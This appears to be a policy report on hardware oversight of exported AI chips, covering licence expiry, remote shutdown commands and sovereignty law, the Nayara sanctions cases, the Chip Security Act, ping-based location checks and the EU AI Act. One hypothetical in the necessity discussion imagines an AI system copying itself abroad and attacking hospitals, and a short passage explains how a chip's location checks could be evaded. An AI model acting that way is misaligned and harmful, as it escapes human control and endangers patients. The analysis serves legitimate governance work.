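When a licence expires, the only official act may be an order to a US company not to sign a file. That looks like ordinary regulation of a domestic company, which the Lotus judgment leaves states largely free to impose.

States are also generally free to stop trading with one another. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that a US trade embargo, a cut in sugar imports and the end of US aid did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It observed that a state need not continue a trade relationship longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. The embargo did breach a treaty of friendship between the two countries, so a commercial treaty could also limit the use of licences.

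A Malaysian lawyer would point out that an embargo leaves people with the goods they already have, whereas an operator whose licence lapses loses the use of chips it bought and still owns. The designer also acted, even if years earlier, by building in a timer that would stop the chips. If a company built a timer into a bridge that would make it collapse unless reset, and then declined to reset it, the company would have done more than fail to supply maintenance.

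This comparison is strongest when the timer is hidden. If the contract disclosed the licence and Malaysia's authorities knew about it when they admitted the chips, the operator bought something closer to a subscription. Even then, Malaysia might have accepted lapses for non-payment without accepting that a foreign government could use them to punish the operator. Malaysia's case would be strongest if the US government withheld renewals from every data centre in the country until Malaysia changed its foreign policy. Pressure on a matter that a state is entitled to decide for itself is the core of unlawful intervention, though the *Nicaragua* judgment shows how reluctant the Court has been to count economic pressure.

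Under present law, a disclosed licence that lapses is closer to an export ban than to a raid. This is an inference, and it depends on the designer doing nothing to end the licence. If the designer sends a message to revoke the licence early, that message is a shutdown command.

### Sending a shutdown command

A command sent across a border to change what a machine does may break international law. Whether it does depends partly on an unresolved argument about sovereignty. Most states that have published a view treat respect for another state's sovereignty as a rule in itself, so in their view a cyber operation can break it without amounting to force or unlawful intervention. The UK accepts sovereignty as a general principle but denies that it is a separate rule. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, an essay on this controversy, describes the criteria for a violation as perhaps the most "operationally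 relevant" legal issue in the field.

Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual follows the majority view and prohibits cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Its experts agreed that an operation does so if it causes physical damage or forces the victim to repair or replace physical components. They disagreed about milder effects, and some would have included an operation that made the victim reinstall an operating system.

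States have since set the limit in different places. The last column applies each position to a command that stops AI chips in a data centre. None of these governments has commented on such a command.

| State and year | Published position | Would a shutdown command breach sovereignty? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK (2018, repeated 2021 and 2022) | No rule beyond the ban on intervention | Not by itself |
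| United States (2021) | Remote operations are not unlawful in themselves, but some may be | Depends on the circumstances |
| Canada (2022) | Needs significant harmful effects; having to reboot or reinstall an operating system is probably not enough | Probably not if the chips soon recover; probably if they need replacing |
| Germany (2021) | Substantial loss of function can be enough without physical damage | Possibly, if it lasts |
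| Norway (2021) | Loss of function may count, for example data made unusable for a substantial period | Possibly, if it lasts |
| France (2019) | Any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means | Yes, if the chips are in France |
| China (2021) | May include unauthorised penetration that disrupts infrastructure | Probably |
| Singapore (2021) | A cyber operation could be a violation "in certain circumstances" | Undecided |

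Malaysia is not among the 24 states on CCDCOE's page. The positions there date from 2022 or earlier, but ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a more recent survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the same centre. By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own positions, and ten more had joined an EU declaration of November 2024. According to the survey, most allies would probably regard substantial harm on another state's territory as a breach and negligible effects as lawful. They would judge anything in between case by case, based on the operation's scope, scale, impact and severity.

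A shutdown command could fall almost anywhere on this scale. Stopping the chips for an hour, after which they recover, would probably be allowed under Canada's test. Triggering an enclosure that destroys its chip would come close to physical damage, the clearest category. The seriousness of a longer interruption would depend on what the chips were doing. Canada regards health care as a governmental function, and gives the example of an operation that blocks access to patient records or emergency services. Stopping a French company's chatbot would be less serious than stopping a Malaysian hospital's diagnostic system on the same rack, and the sender might not know which one the command would stop.

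Some international lawyers judge a remote operation by its purpose rather than the harm it does. In their view, it breaches sovereignty when it usurps a function of the local government, such as law enforcement. The slightly odd result is that the United States would have a weaker legal case if it stopped the chips to punish an export violation than if it stopped them for some unofficial reason, even if the damage were identical. But this approach fits the Lotus rule, which protects a state's monopoly on official power at home and has little to do with damage to machines. Canada partly disagrees, because it does not regard remote activities with negligible foreign effects as enforcement abroad.

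Who sends the command also matters. States disagree about whether a private company acting on its own can violate sovereignty. France's position covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, so a government could not avoid responsibility by having an official tell the designer to send the command. If a general law merely forbids renewals, the company's compliance is harder to attribute to the state in this way, because the company is obeying a rule rather than carrying out a task for the state.

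A state that has breached another's sovereignty may still have an excuse, such as necessity, which ComplexDiscovery describes as a narrow plea for cases of grave and imminent peril. Suppose an AI system on the Malaysian chips is copying itself to other countries and attacking their hospitals. The United States could argue that it had to stop the chips immediately. Under the customary rule, it would have to show that this was the only way to protect an essential interest and that it did not seriously damage an essential interest of Malaysia's. The plea would fail if a call to the Malaysian authorities could have stopped the chips in time, or if the United States had helped to cause the emergency. The second limit could be a problem for the United States because its companies build many of the most capable models.

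US domestic law may also treat a lapse and a command differently. To make a licence lapse, the government only has to forbid the designer to renew it, which is the kind of prohibition export law routinely imposes. To send a command, it may have to force the designer to act, perhaps by signing new firmware. The government's power to compel such help was disputed in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into a dead suspect's iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, recount that the FBI hired somebody else to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so the case did not settle the question. The president's emergency economic powers include a power to "direct and compel" certain dealings in foreign-owned property, but no court has decided whether it covers a shutdown command.

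### What happened when suppliers cut customers off

In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. Some of it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the people holding it found that the machines had been locked remotely. CNN's source said they were trying to bypass the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

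This was a real cross-border shutdown, but it is a weak precedent for the example deployment. The people who lost the use of the machines had no right to them, so the lock protected the owner's property, and no government is known to have ordered the shutdown. The case does show that an owner can disable equipment in a country that would never have consented, and that whoever has the equipment will immediately start looking for a way around the lock.

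The cases of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, are much closer. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU adopted new sanctions against Russia that covered Nayara. According to Verdictum's *Nayara Energy vs Microsoft Corporation*, Microsoft stopped providing services to Nayara four days later. Employees lost access to their email, Teams and the company data on Microsoft's servers. In a statement carried by The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and to products held under "fully paid-up licences".

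Nayara sued in Delhi and moved its staff to Rediff, an Indian email provider. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Nayara's lawyer soon told the judge that Microsoft had restored the services and the matter was resolved. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Nayara had cut production at its refinery because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because of the software.

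WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) quotes Nayara as saying that the court disposed of its petition "in favour of Nayara Energy". But Microsoft had already restored the services by then, so the case is weak authority on whether a supplier may obey foreign sanctions in India. It is better evidence of how quickly a large supplier can reverse its decision when a local court is involved.

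Nayara's dispute with SAP, the German business software company, took much longer and involved something much like an expiring licence. On 24 July 2025 SAP's Indian subsidiary told Nayara that its licence had become inactive because of an "export issue". Nayara wanted technical support and the keys it needed to install SAP software on new hardware and to customise or move its existing software.

Justice Amit Bansal's (2025) order in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* sets out the arguments. Nayara argued that the contract was between two Indian companies, under Indian law, for services in India. It pointed to Article 17 of the EU regulation, under which the sanctions bind people and companies in the EU, EU nationals and EU-incorporated companies anywhere, and others only for business done at least partly in the EU. SAP India replied that its German parent's staff helped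 to provide the support, that the regulation required EU companies to use their "best efforts" to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions, and that supplying Nayara would expose it to criminal penalties in Germany. Read literally, the best-efforts provision puts the duty on the German parent and not on the Indian subsidiary, though this may not help a subsidiary that needs its parent's keys.

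On 23 September 2025 Bansal refused to order SAP India to restore the services before the company had filed a reply. A year later the same court ordered SAP India to restore software and support services immediately, Jha reports in *EU sanctions cannot override contracts*. The ruling is provisional. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports that the court found a breach of contract "prima facie", meaning on a first look at the evidence, and Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026) calls the ruling interim relief. On 18 November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported an order for software support to continue.

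The host state's court sided with the customer against foreign sanctions, which should encourage a Malaysian operator. But the ruling took fourteen months, and chips with a monthly licence would have missed about fourteen renewals by then. The order binds the Indian subsidiary, so if only the German parent can generate a key, the Delhi court may have to rely on the parent's wish to keep doing business in India. A US designer with no subsidiary in Malaysia would have less to lose by ignoring a Malaysian court.

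### What the owner can do about a wrongful shutdown

A contract claim is the most promising remedy, but each company can normally sue only the company it dealt with. The French developer would claim against the Singaporean operator, which would then claim against whoever sold it the chips. Any of these contracts may contain a clause like the one in SAP's support agreement, which excluded liability if export laws prevented delivery or required SAP to suspend its services. Such a clause helps a designer that is obeying a US order, but it should not help one that forgot to sign the file or sent it to the wrong customer.

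An operator needs its chips working again more than it needs damages, so the most valuable remedy is an interim order like the one Nayara obtained. The operator could protect itself better by negotiating terms before it buys, such as a long grace period or a few months of signed licence files held by a third party in Malaysia. The US government might refuse to authorise either arrangement, since both would weaken its control.

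If the designer was obeying the government, the operator could try to overturn the government's decision. This is difficult in the United States because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies. A person or company directly harmed by an individual decision can often appeal within the Commerce Department, and courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the department had exceeded its powers by putting it on a list of restricted foreign companies. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown the obvious excess of authority that such a claim requires. A foreign operator with no US presence would also struggle to claim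 constitutional rights, so the US designer might be a better plaintiff, if it were willing to sue its own regulator.

Sanctioned companies have a clearer route in the EU, where a company like Nayara can ask the General Court to annul its listing. The EU must then show that it had sufficient factual grounds. These cases often take years, and the sanctions usually stay in force meanwhile.

Product liability law is poorly suited to shutdowns because it covers harm from defective products, and a licence that lapses on schedule is working as designed. The operator would need to show a fault, such as a meter that counted the same work twice, or argue that no safe design would stop a hospital's computers without warning. Even then it would probably recover little. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.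 Only individuals can claim under it, mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A patient injured by the shutdown might have a case if the product had reached the EU market, but the French developer could not claim for its lost month of computing. Most US states also bar product liability claims for purely financial loss when a product has harmed only itself.

Suing the government responsible is harder still, because state immunity protects a state from other countries' courts. Most countries now limit immunity to governmental acts and allow claims over commercial ones. An order not to renew a licence for security reasons is plainly governmental. If a US agency held the keys and sold the renewals itself, the operator could call the dispute commercial, but the agency would answer that it withheld the renewal for national security reasons. Some countries also lift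 immunity when a foreign state damages property, but Singapore's statute, for example, requires the act or omission to have happened in Singapore. A similar rule in Malaysia might not cover the example, where the chips are in Malaysia but the order comes from Washington.

The operator would do no better in an American court. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for negligence by US officials but excludes those "arising in a foreign country", and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to any injury suffered abroad, even if the officials made the mistake in the United States. The designer normally has no immunity of its own, which is one more reason most claims would be brought against companies.

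Governments can pursue a claim when the companies cannot. Singapore could take up the operator's case with the United States, and Malaysia could complain that the shutdown violated its sovereignty. Neither could easily get a judgment, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case. Either country would need a treaty that sends the dispute to the Court, or US agreement to let the Court hear it.

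## Does US export law require the device?

As of 9 December 2026, no US law in force requires every exported AI chip to carry a hardware oversight device. Congress may pass a bill within days that would make companies verify that nobody has smuggled their chips to countries such as China. Inspections and paperwork might be enough to comply. The Commerce Department can set stricter conditions for individual companies when they apply for export licences.

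The bill is a response to smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. The group argues that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on this scale and that location verification would help.

This aim is narrower than that of most designers of oversight devices. An official looking for smuggled chips needs to know where they are, but not how much computation they have done or for what purpose.

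### How the Chip Security Act changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* dates from 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* the same month. The House bill gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

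The House bill would also have required Commerce to study, within a year, "workload verification methods", which check what kind of work a chip is doing, and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. Commerce would then have had two more years to require any of these methods it judged appropriate. The law could then have covered all three functions of an oversight device, rather than location alone.

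Later versions gave Commerce more time and companies more choice. Huizenga offered an amendment in August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the version that Rehman quotes. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a second amendment, much longer than the first (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| Version | Deadline for Commerce | What covered chips would need |
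| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 180 days | Mechanisms that carry out location verification |
| August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| March 2026 | One year | A mechanism for reliably verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| June 2026 | One year | The same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |

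Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, produced the longer deadlines. Earlier lobbying may have done so, but the association's written objection of March 2026 can't explain the main change, because the August 2025 amendment already contained the one-year deadline.

The change from location to diversion probably matters more than the extra months. A company can show that its chips have not been diverted without receiving any signal from them, for example by sending an auditor to inspect them. The June wording weakened the requirement again, because Commerce would write the recommendations that limit its own duty and could keep that duty light by recommending very little.

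In July, *Tech* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include the Act. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the House's final version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It contains the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the provisions as new requirements for businesses to track their chips.

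The bill is not yet law. The House could vote on it this week, the Senate has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it. The Business Times expects Congress to finish within days. Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, but it often removes individual provisions first. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to remove a different chip export measure, the GAIN AI Act.

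The June amendment describes in detail how a tracking requirement could work. Negotiators may have changed it before December, so a company planning to comply should check each point against the defence bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long.

### What counts as a chip security mechanism?

Under the June amendment, a chip security mechanism can use software, firmware or hardware, or be purely physical. The definition lists:

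- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- "ping-based location verification", in which a chip exchanges timed signals with a trusted server using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

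The company "attestations" in the amendment are certifications signed by people and involve no cryptography. Commerce could accept them only after determining that the US company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The amendment does not make clear how this condition would apply to a foreign company that Commerce considers reliable.

Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. The operator in the example deployment is Singaporean, so it would probably have to admit auditors or let its chips respond to timed signals, unless Commerce decided to accept the operator's own account. An American cloud company with identical chips next door could certify its own inventory.

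The amendment doesn't specify who would carry out the audits. Private audits would be easier to arrange, because US officials would need Malaysia's consent, but Commerce would be relying on auditors paid by the operator or the exporter.

None of the listed mechanisms has to count computation, report on a chip's workload or stop the chip when a licence expires. The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

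Under these clauses, the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the department to require one. It also expressly preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, which a future administration could try to use to require expiring licences. A chip designer could point out that Congress had avoided asking for such licences, but it would have no clear prohibition to rely on.

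Commerce would also have to assess possible enhancements to the mechanisms within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that. These would include protection against tampering and "any other method" suited to preventing unauthorised use. Commerce would have to estimate how much an attacker would need to spend to defeat each method on a large scale. It could then make enhancements mandatory within two years of an assessment. The May 2025 bill explicitly mentioned workload verification and altering smuggled chips, but this version does not.

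### Who would have to report a missing chip?

Under the May 2025 bill, anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export, re-export or transfer the chips would have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had been diverted to the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

Under the June amendment, Commerce's final rule "may include" a reporting duty, so no company would have to report under this provision until Commerce imposed the duty and specified who bore it. The 2025 bill required a report when a company learned that something was wrong, whereas the 2026 version could require one whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, but a long network failure could still force an honest operator to report itself.

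Commerce could separately keep a register of covered chips abroad, with the location and current end user of each. It could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to provide the necessary information. This might include the Taiwanese manufacturer in the example, even though the amendment exempts companies that only manufacture chips from the mechanism requirement. It is less clear whether the register would name as end user the Singaporean operator, which owns the chips and decides who gets access to them, or the French developer, which uses them.

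The amendment would extend existing export law's confidentiality rules to this information, along with the exemption that keeps most export control decisions out of ordinary court review. If the register wrongly showed that an operator had lost 500 chips, the operator would have few ways to challenge the error in court and would have to persuade Commerce to correct it.

### How soon would the rules apply?

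If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and it kept the June deadlines, the schedule would be:

| Latest date | What Commerce would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| Late July 2027 | Recommend mechanisms to Congress |
| Late September 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| End of December 2027 | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| End of December 2028 | Finish its first assessment of enhancements |
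| End of December 2030 | Make the first enhancements mandatory, if it wants to |

Rehman objects that some of these periods are too long, expecting very advanced AI to arrive before they end, but notes that they are maximums, so Commerce could move faster.

The first set of mechanisms would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Commerce would probably have to add any better method invented after that date as an enhancement. This wording favours inspections and existing chip features over more ambitious devices that still need research.

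The requirement would apply when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so chips already running in Malaysia could stay there without a mechanism. They might need one if the operator later sold them or put them to a different use. Commerce could still try to verify the location of chips exported before the rule, because the amendment separately lets it check products that have already left the United States. Some existing chips might be able to respond to timed signals if their designer provided a firmware update.

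Commerce could also waive the requirements. It would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have not dealt adequately with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with supporting figures. If Malaysian operators began buying Chinese processors to avoid American tracking, Nvidia would presumably ask for a waiver.

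### What Commerce can already require

Existing export law lets Commerce attach conditions to a licence without a new act of Congress, and breaking a condition is itself an export violation. The licence holder must pass the relevant conditions on to the other companies they bind. Commerce could therefore allow the US designer to ship chips to the Singaporean operator only if the chips answer timed signals, or only if the operator admits an auditor twice a year.

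Commerce can use this power only when a licence is required, so the power became much more useful when the November 2026 rule extended licensing to Malaysia. Before then, the operator might have received its chips without a licence application, leaving Commerce nothing to attach a condition to. The American company next door might still not need an application, because the rule has an exemption for recipients headquartered in the US.

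BIS can quickly extend licence requirements to more sales. In August 2022, without first publishing a rule, it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. In 2024 it created a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to provide information on their customers and security, and accept on-site reviews by US officials.

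Neither measure required a hardware oversight device, and no court has decided whether Commerce can require one through a licence condition. The export statute is worded broadly enough to make it plausible that Commerce can. The argument would be strongest for a condition that helps detect diversion, since that is what export licensing is for. A condition requiring chips to report how much computation went into a customer's AI model would be easier to challenge, because it is less closely related to export control.

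Licence conditions have drawbacks as a general policy. They bind only those who need the Commerce Department's approval, they can differ between applicants, and BIS normally keeps them confidential. The Malaysian government, for example, might have to ask its country's data centres what they had promised the US government.

### The November rule and customers who never touch the chips

Location verification does little to help enforce the November rule's limits on data centres that serve Chinese companies. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet while the chips stay at the location specified in the export licence.

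Suppose the operator has 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 and rents 800 of them to a company in Beijing, just over the rule's threshold of roughly 760. All 10,000 would answer a timed signal from Malaysia, and an inspector would find them all in their cabinets.

Detecting the violation requires knowing who the customer is and who ultimately owns it. A computation meter could show how much the customer had used, but the ownership information would have to come from documents. A shell company in Singapore could defeat the ownership check without tampering with the hardware.

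The rule applies to suppliers that know where their chips will go and what they will be used for. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by refusing to look at obvious warning signs. An oversight device could therefore create legal risk for a designer that receives detailed usage reports and ignores a suspicious pattern, because BIS could use those reports as evidence of what the designer knew. This is an inference from the general definition of knowledge, but the risk gives designers another reason to prefer devices that report to somebody else.

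The defence bill may go further. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said it would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. BIS has traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export of the machine. A remote-access requirement could mean that the rental itself needs a licence, even if no chip moves. Whether the French developer needed one would depend on which customers and countries Commerce chose to cover.

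The initial study in the June amendment also seems to cover remote access, since Commerce would have to look for mechanisms that show whether chips have been illegally "diverted or accessed". But the mandatory mechanism would only have to verify diversion, so the first devices could satisfy the Act without providing any information about remote customers.

### How a timed signal limits a chip's location

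Ping-based verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. For example, a trusted server in Singapore could use this limit to check the location of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia.

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
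3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing replies in advance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip can be at most 1,000 km from the server. Each additional millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

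Hainan, the nearest likely place for a Chinese data centre, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so this chip is not in China. Even if a smuggler had a link that carried signals at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,500 km from Singapore.

The same reply cannot show that the chip is in Malaysia, because the 1,000 km circle includes Singapore and Jakarta as well as all of peninsular Malaysia. More servers would narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside every server's circle, but nearby places would still be hard to tell apart. Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, which both have data centres, are only about 50 km apart, on opposite sides of Singapore. A signal makes the round trip between them in half a millisecond, and ordinary delays in network equipment can be longer.

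How much this matters depends on the legal question. The June amendment addresses diversion to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. Malaysia and Indonesia are both acceptable locations for that purpose. The May 2025 bill would have required companies to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location on its licence application, and a server in Singapore often could not provide that information.

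Location checks are also much easier in countries far from China. A chip in São Paulo could take 80 milliseconds to answer a local server and still be shown to be outside China, because that delay would limit its distance from the server to 8,000 km. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under two milliseconds.

Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, and routing the signal and signing the number both take time. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, it adds 500 km to the limit. The server could subtract the usual signing time, but anyone who found a way to sign faster could then place the chip farther away than the server believed.

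A smuggler in Shenzhen gains nothing by relaying the messages through a computer in Johor, because the signal still has to reach Shenzhen and return. The smuggler could do better by extracting the private key from the chip and putting it in the Johor computer, which could then answer in place of the chip. The calculated distance would be correct for the Johor computer, not for the chip. The reliability of timed signals therefore depends on how well the key is protected.

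The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip from any network the server can reach. A verification scheme therefore has to treat a missing response as suspicious, even though chips whose owners follow the rules also fail to respond quite often.

### Why rare smuggling produces many false alarms

Suppose a million chips are abroad and a server checks each one once. For illustration, assume the check flags 99% of smuggled chips, because they don't respond or respond too slowly, and 1% of the other chips, because of faults and maintenance.

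| Smuggled chips among the million | Smuggled chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 29,700 | 9,700 | 75% |

If each flagged chip were in a different cabinet, investigators in the first case would visit about eleven data centre cabinets for every smuggled chip they found missing. The third case may be closer to the reported scale of smuggling. At an assumed $30,000 each, the $1 billion of chips in the Financial Times report would be about 33,000 chips. But smuggling is unlikely to be spread evenly, so the share of correct flags could be very high for one distributor and almost zero for another.

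Repeating the check every week would produce about 520,000 false flags a year in the first case. If a careless rule required a report to BIS for each one, the agency would have less time for the smuggling cases it is already struggling to investigate.

A better rule would require several failures before anyone files a report. If failures were independent, an honest chip would have a one-in-a-million chance of failing three checks in a row, so a million chips would produce about one false alarm. The scheme would still flag about 97% of the smuggled chips. Real failures are not independent, because when a data centre loses its connection, thousands of chips fail their checks together, possibly for days. The June amendment's "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism would help, but it would also give a smuggler time to move the chips.

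Simulations can test many such assumptions together. In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used more than 10 million simulated scenarios to compare five verification methods on four criteria. Such a simulation can show which assumptions matter most, but someone still has to measure how often real chips fail to respond and what it costs to extract a key from one.

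### Do chip companies think tracking is feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

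Foster's account is second-hand and he supports the bill, but it is plausible because Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in. He was also a physicist before entering Congress, so he is less likely than most legislators to have misunderstood a technical conversation.

The two statements may be compatible. An engineer can be confident of making a chip answer a timed signal while a trade association worries about running the system for every member's products, on networks the members don't control, with penalties when it fails. "Untested" is a fair description of that larger system, because an optional tool for customers who want to find their own chips has not had to withstand owners trying to hide them.

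"Infeasible" is harder to defend as a criticism of the whole bill, because the March version already let Commerce choose inspections, and counting machines in warehouses is a long-established practice. The objection makes more sense if the association feared that Commerce would choose timed signals for everyone, or that inspecting millions of chips would be impractical.

This dispute could affect what the law requires, because the Act allows only techniques that are feasible when it is enacted. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have 210 days to consult the industry and outside experts, analyse the costs and recommend mechanisms. The department could ask Nvidia to put in writing what Foster says the company told him in private.

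## Do AI safety laws require the device or accept its records?

None of the main AI safety laws in force in December 2026 requires a hardware oversight device. Unlike export law, which controls where chips go, these laws deal with what AI models might do, and developers comply with them mostly by writing documents. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, the UK's approach and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 all relied on developers to report their own computing figures. None of the three had an independent technical way to check those figures.

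A device could provide that check if a regulator had the power to require it or a reason to accept its records. The European Commission has the broadest relevant powers, but it probably could not issue a general order to install hardware. Almost everywhere, a developer could offer device records as evidence, but no regulator would have to believe them.

### Which EU rules already apply?

The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

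| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to investigate and fine the developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Human oversight and logging for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

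National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. So the EU rules most relevant to a computation meter already apply, while those most relevant to an off switch will not apply for at least a year.

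### Does the EU's "stop" button have to be hardware?

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems while they are running. As appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the system when technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

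Software is enough for this. A hiring tool could have a button that stops it from ranking applicants and sends the remaining applications to a human recruiter. The employer could press the button without knowing which country the chips are in.

An expiring licence would be a poor substitute. Article 14 gives control to the people the deployer assigns to oversight, but the key holder controls the licence. A lapsed licence also affects everything running on the chip, including other customers' work. If the lapse only slows the chip to 1% of its speed, the AI system keeps running but may give its answers too late.

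The requirement for a safe state is harder still to meet. An AI system that helps run a water network may need to hand control to a human operator before it stops, and a chip that halts in the middle of a calculation does not do this. Article 15 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults, and mentions backup plans as a way to achieve this. A provider that knows a foreign key holder can stop its chips would have to plan for the device as one of its hazards, and would have good reason to arrange spare capacity elsewhere.

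National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, and they can order a provider to correct a non-compliant system or withdraw it. Such an order mainly concerns the result the provider must achieve. If a provider's stop button didn't work, the authority could require one that did, but it would have trouble justifying a demand for special chips if a software fix would do.

Device records might be more useful for logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. A count of operations is little help with most of this. For example, it cannot show whether a hiring tool rejected an applicant unfairly.

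A signed report identifying the software could help an auditor detect that the provider had modified it. The device could compute a short digital fingerprint of the software at start-up, and any later change to the software would produce a different fingerprint. Even correcting a spelling mistake would change the fingerprint, so somebody would still have to decide whether the modification was substantial.

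### Would a meter help to show how much computation a model used?

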